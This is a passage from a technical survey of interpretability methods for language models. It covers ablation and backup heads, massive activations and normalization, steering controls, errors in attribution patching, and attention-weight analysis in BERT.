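Other components do react to ablations. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when that head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

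### A test on backup heads

Since rescaling can look like repair, reports that some heads take over from others need checking. The best-known example is from GPT-2 Small, which should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified eight backup heads that copy the name when the name movers are missing.

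In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether normalization could explain this. When they zeroed the three name movers, the gap between the logits of the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then scored each of the other 141 heads by how much more its ablation changed the model's output once the name movers were gone. To check whether this score ranked the eight known backups above the rest, they used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The score had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking heads by ordinary single ablation.

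To rule out rescaling, they recorded the scale at every LayerNorm in the unmodified run and reused those scales in the ablated runs:

| Measure | Live scale | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for finding the backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Average growth in effect, backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average growth in effect, other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth when the normalization scale was frozen, so they aren't a normalization artifact. Freezing the scale lowered the other heads' average growth by 0.029, twice the drop for the backups. The unfrozen scale had made unrelated heads look more important after the ablation, which partly hid the real backups.

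The heads' direct contributions to the gap between the names support the same conclusion. After the ablation, the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the remaining 133 heads' total rose from −0.77 to 0.39. A change in the final scale multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't turn a negative total positive. The scale would also have to fall to a third of its original value to triple the backups' contribution on its own. These figures also suggest that the eight documented backups supply only about half of the compensation, since the other heads' total rose by slightly more.

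Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not react. The gap between the names shrank by a further 0.57, so the model uses the backups' response. As a separate check, they removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets revealed the backups no better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.40.

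The type of ablation made a modest difference. With the live scale, the AUC was 0.941 for zero ablation, 0.961 for resample ablation and 0.974 for mean ablation. Zero ablation did worst, which is consistent with the finding that it disturbs the scale most, but it also differs from the others in ways unrelated to the scale.

These results come from one circuit in one small model, so they don't contradict Rushing and Nanda's evidence from ordinary text. Rescaling can account for much of one head's apparent repair but very little of another's, and freezing the scale is a direct way to distinguish these cases.

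### Removing massive activations

Rescaling is at its most extreme when researchers ablate a massive activation. In the test mentioned earlier, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Model | Measure | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy on five tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
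| Llama 2 13B | Perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | Average accuracy on five tasks | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

In the 7B model, zeroing just four values was enough to do this. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

The damage shows that the model depends on these values, but it doesn't show that they carry information about the text. The last column is strong evidence that they don't. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, describes them as implicit parameters of the model. On that view, zeroing a massive activation is like deleting a weight that every later layer depends on.

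The damage also doesn't show that the missing coordinate itself was what mattered, because zeroing it changes the whole normalized vector. In the earlier example of a stream with one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 at 1, zeroing the outlier lowers the scale from 15.7 to 1. RMSNorm then gives every ordinary coordinate a value of 1 instead of 0.064. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same factor for models that generate video. If the outlier has magnitude $A$ and the squares of the other coordinates sum to $E$, it shrinks the others by

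$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+A^2/E}}$$

The control with median-sized values doesn't address this, since removing a value of 0.2 leaves the scale almost unchanged. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control. Zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M lowered its accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6%. The activations in the two sets differ greatly in magnitude. A better-matched control would move the large value to a different coordinate, which keeps the RMSNorm scale the same and changes only the direction.

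Su and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects in their hybrid models. They zeroed the four largest coordinates at the input to every full attention layer, once with the scale recomputed and once with it frozen at its value before zeroing. In a 340-million-parameter model, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% with the recomputed scale and to 15.2% with the frozen one. Freezing the scale thus prevented about 44% of the loss, which suggests that rescaling caused a large part of it.

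In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, however, freezing the scale made the damage worse on three of the four tasks. On one of them, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 41.4% with the live scale and to 19.5% with the frozen scale.

Freezing the scale is also unnatural here. In the example above, deleting the outlier without rescaling leaves a vector only about 6% of its usual length. Neither freezing nor recomputing the scale isolates the coordinate's importance.

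The effect also varies a great deal between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the test more widely:

| Model | Original perplexity on WikiText | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
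| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The paper found no clear rule for which models break, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models where massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant and disappear suddenly. One possible reason is that zeroing at a single layer removes only what has built up by that layer. In OPT, where the values accumulate over many layers, later layers could restore them. If so, a small effect wouldn't prove that the model doesn't depend on massive activations.

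### Steering with large vectors

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while a model runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, as with the refusal direction in OLMo 3. Its norm can be as large as the stream's, so adding it also affects the scale.

Adding a steering vector that is perpendicular to the stream and $c$ times as long increases the stream's length by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The next normalization then divides everything else in the stream by that factor. A vector half as long as the stream shrinks the rest by 11%, one of equal length by 29%, and one twice as long by 55%. As the vector keeps growing, it makes up nearly all of the normalized stream. This is consistent with *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which proves that the effect of steering on a transformer's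 prediction error levels off for very strong steering.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the residual stream. Adding any random vector of a given length therefore causes normalization to shrink the rest of the stream by nearly the same amount, which makes random vectors a useful control. If a steering vector changes behaviour no more than random vectors of the same length do, its direction may not matter.

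Reblitz-Richardson describes a case that failed this control. An early experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction associated with harmful requests and reported that 23% of its replies flipped between compliance and refusal. The later check used 100 requests and added vectors at layer 12, at half and at the full length of the stream. It compared the harm direction with 20 random directions:

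| Steering vector | Replies flipped, half length | Replies flipped, full length |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions, 95th percentile | 61% | 83% |

The random directions pushed the model's margin between the two kinds of reply towards zero, and the percentages describe flips among the majority of items with margins near zero. The harm direction moved every margin further towards the safe side, by 2.1 and 2.6 on average, starting from −1.8. Counting flips did not detect this consistent effect at all and made random vectors look much more powerful. With only 20 directions, the 95th percentile reflects the one or two most disruptive, so a typical random direction may have flipped far fewer replies.

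Reblitz-Richardson doesn't attribute this to rescaling. Rescaling plausibly contributed, because shrinking the rest of the stream weakens what the model has already computed about the request, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shrinking the margin by 11% or 29% would move it from −1.8 to about −1.6 or −1.3, which is still negative. The random vectors must also have disrupted later computation or shifted the margin directly. Repeating the test with frozen scales would show how much rescaling matters.

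Other steering effects do depend on direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested 109 combinations of settings and found an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, while three kinds of control produced gains near zero. One control used random vectors of equal length, and another used vectors computed after shuffling the prompt labels. The third matched how much the steering disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts. This control is the most demanding because vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by very different amounts.

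Even if a steering vector has a larger effect than a random direction, that effect may not be specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models with function vectors, which are meant to represent a task such as translating a word, and compared them with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the right task's vector had an effect of 0.824, while four other directions had at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, well above a random direction's 0.175, but three other structured directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665, so the right vector's effect was not specific to the task.

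The strength of steering also needs a common unit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average stream lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 10 is therefore 0.6% of the stream's length in the first and 29% in the last. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes stating the strength as a fraction $c$ of the stream's length, with $\hat d$ as the steering direction scaled to length 1:

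$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d$$

The average length of the residual stream depends on where the analyst measures it. In Qwen, it was 1,577 over the prompt, including the formatting tokens at its start, but only about 840 over the model's reply. Adding a vector of length 1,000 should lengthen a stream of 1,577 by 18% and one of 840 by 56%, and the measured increase was 57%. Massive activations at the start of the prompt probably raised its average, so it is better to measure the length at the steered positions.

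Some methods restore the stream's original length after adding the vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses this to study changes in direction separately from changes in length. In a pre-norm model, restoring the length doesn't undo the shrinking of everything else in the stream, because the next block normalizes the stream anyway and receives the same input either way. It does increase the relative effect of later layers' outputs, because they are added to a shorter stream.

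### Choosing the intervention and its controls

The right design depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Choice | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | How much does the component's response to this particular input matter? |
| Resample ablation | What happens if the component responds to an unrelated input instead? |
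| Patching from a closely matched prompt | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts? |
| Live scale | What does the model do after the change? |
| Frozen scale | How much of the change remains without rescaling? |
| Random vector of equal length | Would any push of this size have the same effect? |
| Vector from shuffled labels | Does the effect depend on the contrast between the two sets of prompts? |
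| Vectors for other concepts or tasks | Is the effect specific to this concept? |
| Vector that disturbs unrelated prompts equally | Is the effect more than general disruption? |

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization during ablation or avoiding zero ablation, but these remedies fix different problems. With the scale frozen, zero ablation no longer causes rescaling, but it still removes the component's constant output. Mean ablation keeps the constant output but still lets the scale change.

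They also suggest path patching, which changes what one component passes to a chosen later component while leaving its other paths unchanged. This is useful for testing whether two components are connected.

Precise effect sizes matter less when the aim is only to decide which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and Rushing and Nanda expect most of these to stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline components are the most likely to be misclassified, so it is worth ablating them twice, once with the normalization scale recomputed and once with it frozen.

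An analyst who freezes the scale should also report which normalizations were frozen. Freezing only the final one removes the direct rescaling of the logits, but earlier normalizations can still change the inputs to later heads and MLP layers. Gong and colleagues froze every normalization, which is the stronger test of whether a head's response depends on rescaling.

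## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each of them is impractical. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. It assumes that the output changes linearly with the patched activation, but normalization layers are nonlinear.

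### The straight-line estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the score under study, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, as a function of one activation $a$. A patch changes $a$ to $a+\delta$. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of $a$. One backward pass computes it for every activation in the model, and two forward passes record the activations on the two prompts. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, these three passes are about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

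Nanda recommends using the method to find candidate components, which the analyst then tests with actual patching. A falsely flagged component does little harm because the actual patch exposes the error. Missing a component is worse because the analyst probably never tests it.

### What RMSNorm does to a gradient

With gain 1, RMSNorm maps a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates to $x/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the normalization scale. A change in $x$ also changes $\rho$, at the rate $x/(d\rho)$, so the derivative has two terms:

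$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{x}{\rho}\right) = \frac{I}{\rho} - \frac{x}{\rho^2}\cdot\frac{x^\top}{d\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{d\rho^2}\right)$$

Since $d\rho^2$ is the squared length of $x$, the subtracted matrix projects a change onto $x$. A small change along $x$ therefore has no effect on the output. RMSNorm divides any perpendicular change by $\rho$.

Both facts are exact for tiny changes, but patches are often large. Suppose the score is the first coordinate of the normalized vector, so the readout is (1, 0). At (1, 1) the scale is 1 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Patching the stream to (7, 1) changes it by (6, 0), so the estimated change in the score is 3.0, while the true change is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4.

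Patching in the other direction starts at (7, 1), where the scale is 5 and the gradient is (0.004, −0.028). The estimated effect of patching to (1, 1) is −0.024, while the true change is −0.4. For the same two activations, the estimate is either 7.5 times too large or about 17 times too small, depending on which run the analyst starts from. The underestimate is more dangerous because it makes the component look irrelevant. Computing the estimate from both ends takes one more backward pass and would reveal a disagreement like this.

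Massive activations make $\rho$ large. In the earlier stream with one coordinate at 1,000 and 4,095 at 1, $\rho$ is 15.7, so gradients for the ordinary coordinates are about a sixteenth of what they would be without the outlier. These smaller gradients correctly estimate the effects of small patches to those coordinates.

The gradient estimate is badly wrong for a patch that removes the massive activation. Setting the outlier to zero raises each ordinary normalized coordinate by 0.936, from 0.064 to 1, but the estimated rise is only 0.064. Attribution patching, which relies on this estimate, could therefore rank a massive activation low even in a model like Llama 2 7B, where zeroing it ruins the model's predictions.

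### Is normalization the main source of error?

In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching agreed well with activation patching for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda partly blames LayerNorm, which he calls "a particularly thorny non-linearity", for the poor results on whole residual streams. He had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the stream near the last layer, where few other nonlinearities remain.

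The size of a change should matter because LayerNorm's derivative drops the part that lies along the stream. A small component's output is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so little is lost. Replacing the entire stream is a large change, and much of it can lie along the original vector. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* also lists attribution patching among the methods that LayerNorm makes awkward.

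Baroni and colleagues tested this belief on two copies of GPT-2 Small, one fine-tuned normally and one fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. They used 480 indirect-object prompts, in which the model must choose between two names, as in the earlier Mary and John example. They patched the residual stream before each block, where the gradient method is known to do badly.

For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the other model's, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LayerNorm brought no improvement. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports the same conclusion.

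In their LessWrong post, Baroni and colleagues infer that other nonlinearities, such as the softmax and the MLP layers, must be the main limit on the approximation's accuracy. This goes slightly beyond what the test shows, because fine-tuning also changed the weights. The remaining nonlinearities may now be more strongly curved, which could cancel any gain from removing LayerNorm. The result shows that a GPT-2 without LayerNorm is no easier to approximate, but not how much of the original model's error came from LayerNorm.

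A more direct test would keep the original weights and freeze every normalization scale, both in the patched run and in the gradient. Comparing results with and without freezing would show how much normalization adds to the error.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error itself. They extend the Taylor expansion by one term:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

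$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how the gradient changes with the activation. For MLP neurons, they found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch.

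But the downstream network contains every later normalization layer, along with the softmaxes and MLP layers, so we can't tell from this finding whether normalization is responsible. Zhang and Wang count LayerNorm among the nearly linear operations, but they don't test that assumption separately.

In the paper's Pythia-410M results, the median relative error was 35.2% for patches to a neuron just before its activation function and 4.3% for patches just after it. Both patches should have the same true effect, and only the activation function lies between them. So for neurons, that function seems to cause most of the error, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion. The local estimate that failed in the paper's comparison was $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, where $f$ is the activation function and $z$ its input. It may have failed because it leaves out how strongly the neuron's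 output affects the score.

The 4.3% median error includes the effect of everything downstream of the neuron, including normalization. Attention heads in GPT-2 Small had a similar median error of 5.1%. Normalization is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for a typical small component in these models, although medians could hide large errors in the few components with the largest effects. For GPT-2 Small's whole residual stream, the median error was 42.1%, and removing LayerNorm didn't help there. We think this is fairly good evidence against the common belief, at least for small models.

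We can't learn much about sink tokens from either study. The two prompts in a pair usually start with the same token, which can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is identical in both runs and patching it has no effect. Removing LayerNorm also changes the sink token's vector. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector had a length of about 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm and 300 to 500 in the model without it.

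It is also unclear how normalization affects these estimates in large modern models. Zhang and Wang included Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B but didn't vary the normalization, and the LayerNorm-free comparison used only GPT-2 Small.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attention sinks can also make gradient estimates inaccurate because of the softmax. In the earlier example, the first of 100 tokens has a score 8 higher than the others and takes 97% of the attention. Suppose a patch to the query raises one other token's score by 10. That token's attention weight rises from 0.0003 to 0.88, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.003 because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point. An analyst relying on this estimate would miss a patch that moves most of the head's attention away from the sink.

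AtP\*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, corrects this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A separate change, GradDrop, deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 3 on the score and an effect of −2.9 through later layers, as can happen with self-repair. The true total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the second effect by 3% gives an estimate of about 0.01. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the cancellation depends on one layer, blocking that layer removes it and raises the average. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

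Both changes helped Kramár and colleagues find important components that the ordinary estimate missed in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. GradDrop helped less on average over many prompts, because the cancellations vary between prompts. Neither change corrects for normalization specifically, although GradDrop might help where rescaling causes the cancellation.

Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. They had to reimplement AtP\*, and they say GradDrop suppresses gradients where a component's activation region changes, which isn't how Kramár and colleagues define it. The comparison may therefore be unfair to AtP\*.

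### Following the curve

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate. Computing the whole Hessian $H$ would take far too much computation, but a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly. Computing this product takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one.

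Integrated gradients also follows the path from the old activation to the new one, but it uses only the gradient and averages it over many points. With enough points, it gives the exact effect of the patch. The earlier two-coordinate example shows how these methods behave when normalization is the only nonlinearity:

| Estimate | (1, 1) to (7, 1) | (7, 1) to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.4 | −0.4 |
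| Attribution patching | 3.0 | −0.024 |
| One second-order step | −10.5 | −0.054 |
| Five second-order steps | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Integrated gradients, midpoints of ten steps | 0.39 | −0.39 |

A single second-order step can be much worse than no correction, because the curvature at the starting point doesn't last for the whole patch. Zhang and Wang saw a milder version of this in a real model. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

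| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

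The paper's headline result, an error reduction of up to 82%, comes from the fourth row. The same correction in the same model removed only about 8% of the error on facts.

For facts on Gemma-2-2B, the two multi-step methods agree with each other to within 0.1 points, yet both are about 40% off. This is also odd, because both should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Sharp bends between the sampled points might explain the error. The estimated patch might also differ in some way from the one used to measure the true effect, in which case adding steps would not remove the error.

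Without the correction, an analyst would probably have missed one attention head in GPT-2 Small. Head 11 in layer 4 ranked 7th by its true effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

The compute required depends on how many components share a pass. Patching one head exactly takes a single forward pass, so a correction that needs separate backward passes for each head takes more compute than exact patching. Integrated gradients with ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

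They make the second-order correction affordable by computing it for all components together. But if every component moves at once, the product for component $i$ becomes

$$(H\delta)_i = \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes interactions with all the other components. The correction for a patch to component $i$ alone needs only the term with $j = i$. The shared calculation is therefore a good substitute only when the interactions are small.

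Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the ordinary estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose error exceeded 50%. Calculating the score requires the one-step correction, so using it to decide where to apply that correction saves little computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components to re-estimate with several steps or patch exactly.

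### Treating the scale as a constant

Another approach uses less compute and changes the backward pass instead of adding to it. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a replacement model with the same forward pass but different rules for the backward pass. The rule for normalization treats the scale as a constant, as does AttnLRP, another relevance method for transformers.

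The reason is that ordinary gradients don't divide the output correctly between the coordinates. At (7, 1), the gradient is (0.004, −0.028), and its dot product with the vector is 7 × 0.004 − 1 × 0.028 = 0. The two coordinates' contributions cancel, although the score is 1.4. If we hold the scale fixed at 5, the gradient is (0.2, 0) and the contributions add up to 1.4, as they do in direct logit attribution.

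RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

This large improvement can't be credited to the normalization rule alone, because RelP also treats attention weights as constants, replaces each activation function with multiplication by a constant, and halves the gradient through multiplicative gates. The correlation would also be the same if every estimate were three times too large, so the result supports using RelP to rank components more than to measure the size of their effects.

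Freezing the scale in the backward pass leaves out everything a patch does by changing the divisor. In the two-coordinate example, this can make the estimate better or worse:

| Patch | True change | Ordinary gradient | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (7, 1) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (7, 1) to (1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.024 | −1.2 |
| (7, 1) to (14, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| (1, 7) to (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0 |

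In the second row, the frozen scale gives an estimate three times too large, but the analyst would still notice the component. In the third row, the patch only doubles the vector, so the frozen estimate shows an effect where there is none. In the last row, the patch removes the equivalent of a confidence neuron, and the frozen estimate misses its effect entirely.

Nanda considers freezing reasonable if the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything important. Confidence neurons are a known case where it does. Treating attention weights as constants has a similar drawback. In the sink example, RelP's estimate would leave out any effect a patch has by moving the head's attention to another token.

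Attribution graphs, which show how interpretable features influence one another and the output on a single prompt, involve the same tradeoff. To build them, researchers freeze the normalization denominators, and usually the attention weights, at their values from the original run. The influences on a feature then add up linearly, which makes the graph much easier to read. But if a feature acts mainly by enlarging the residual stream, the graph leaves out that effect, and it doesn't show why a head attended where it did. The way to check whether an edge predicts a real effect is to change a feature and run the full model with the denominators recomputed.

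### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

Researchers can also reduce the error without knowing which nonlinearity caused it. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) run exact patches on a small, representative sample of components and compare the results with the gradient estimates. They add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked, and use their remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

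In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this correction used 256 exact patches per layer and lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

They also tried learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task and correcting for it. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on indirect-object prompts in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. An analyst should therefore test a learned correction against some exact patches before relying on it.

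Exact patching recomputes the normalization scales, so the errors it reveals in the gradient estimates include any error from normalization. But shifting every estimate by the same amount can't correct the estimate for a neuron whose error is unusual, such as one that writes to a massive activation. Analysts should patch such neurons directly, even when their gradient estimates are small.

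## Reading attention weights when one token absorbs them

Attention weights are easier to obtain than any patching estimate, because the model computes them on every run. Researchers often plot them as a map of which tokens a head uses. In a model with an attention sink, the map may show little more than one bright column at the first token, even though the head usually doesn't get most of its information from that token.

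### Weight times value

At position $i$, a head adds the following vector to the residual stream:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after the head's output matrix $W_O$ maps it back to the residual stream's dimension. The length of token $j$'s contribution is its weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. A token with weight 0.9 and an $f(x_j)$ of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, which is less than a fifth of the 0.5 contributed by a token with weight 0.1 and an $f(x_j)$ of length 5.

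*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) shows that attention sinks in Llama-3.1-8B have short value vectors, which it calls "value-state drains."

### From weights to lengths in BERT

Researchers first worked through this problem in BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT's input has a separator token after each passage. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators. If attention were spread evenly over a typical 128-token input with two separators, they would receive about 1.6% of it.

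Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to separators is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In a layer 8 head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to a separator. Another explanation was that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If so, heads updating a separator should attend broadly over the passage, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to separators.

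As a further test, they measured how much the model's loss would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to separators were very small. The formula for the head's output helps explain why:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = \nabla_{y_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot f(x_j)$$

A short $f(x_j)$ makes this gradient small, although a long vector in a direction that doesn't affect the loss would do the same.

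*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the vectors directly on the same Wikipedia data. The separators contributed little despite their large weights. Across heads and positions, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

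This finding contradicted the common assumption that a token's weight measures its contribution, but it supported Clark and colleagues' view that attention to separators is a no-op. Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the average attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). An analyst looking only at weights would miss that common words contribute less to the output of BERT's heads.

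Attention weights are less misleading when no special token is involved. The lengths of the transformed vectors within a typical head had a standard deviation equal to 22% of their average, so a large difference in weight between two ordinary words usually means a real difference in contribution.

### Adding the residual connection and normalization

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the analysis to the whole attention block, including the residual, the vector to which the model adds the heads' output. BERT is post-norm, so LayerNorm acts on the sum $y$ of the attention output and the residual. They split the result by giving each piece $y_j$ of that sum the scale of the whole:

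$$g(y_j) = \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - \mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)}$$

This is the frozen scale again, and the pieces add up exactly to the block's output, apart from the bias. They then took the length of everything that came from other tokens and divided it by that length plus the length of what came from the token itself. The average of this "mixing ratio" depends heavily on what the analysis includes (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT):

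| Included in the measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights times values | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights times values, and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The largest correction comes from the residual, which has a much larger norm than the attention output. LayerNorm lowers the ratio further, but by less. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this final drop to the learned gain, which shrinks the attention output more than the residual. Dividing by $\sigma(y)$ doesn't change the ratio because it scales both parts equally.

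They conclude that each attention block mixes in much less context than earlier work assumed. This could explain why other researchers were able to overwrite many heads' attention patterns with little loss of performance. Masked positions, where BERT must infer a word from its context, had higher ratios of 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers.

A low ratio in each layer can still add up to a lot of mixing across layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's own vector, only about 8% would remain unmixed at the end. This figure is rough because lengths aren't true shares and the calculation ignores the MLP layers.

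### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

Two later methods trace contributions back to the input tokens. ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, keeps the same split and the same scale but doesn't score a piece by its length. Length ignores direction, and a few outlier dimensions can dominate it because it squares every coordinate. ALTI instead measures how close each token's piece $T_j$ is to the block's output $y$:

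$$c_j \propto \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinates. The scores at each position sum to 1, and multiplying the layers' score matrices gives each input token's share of the final vector.

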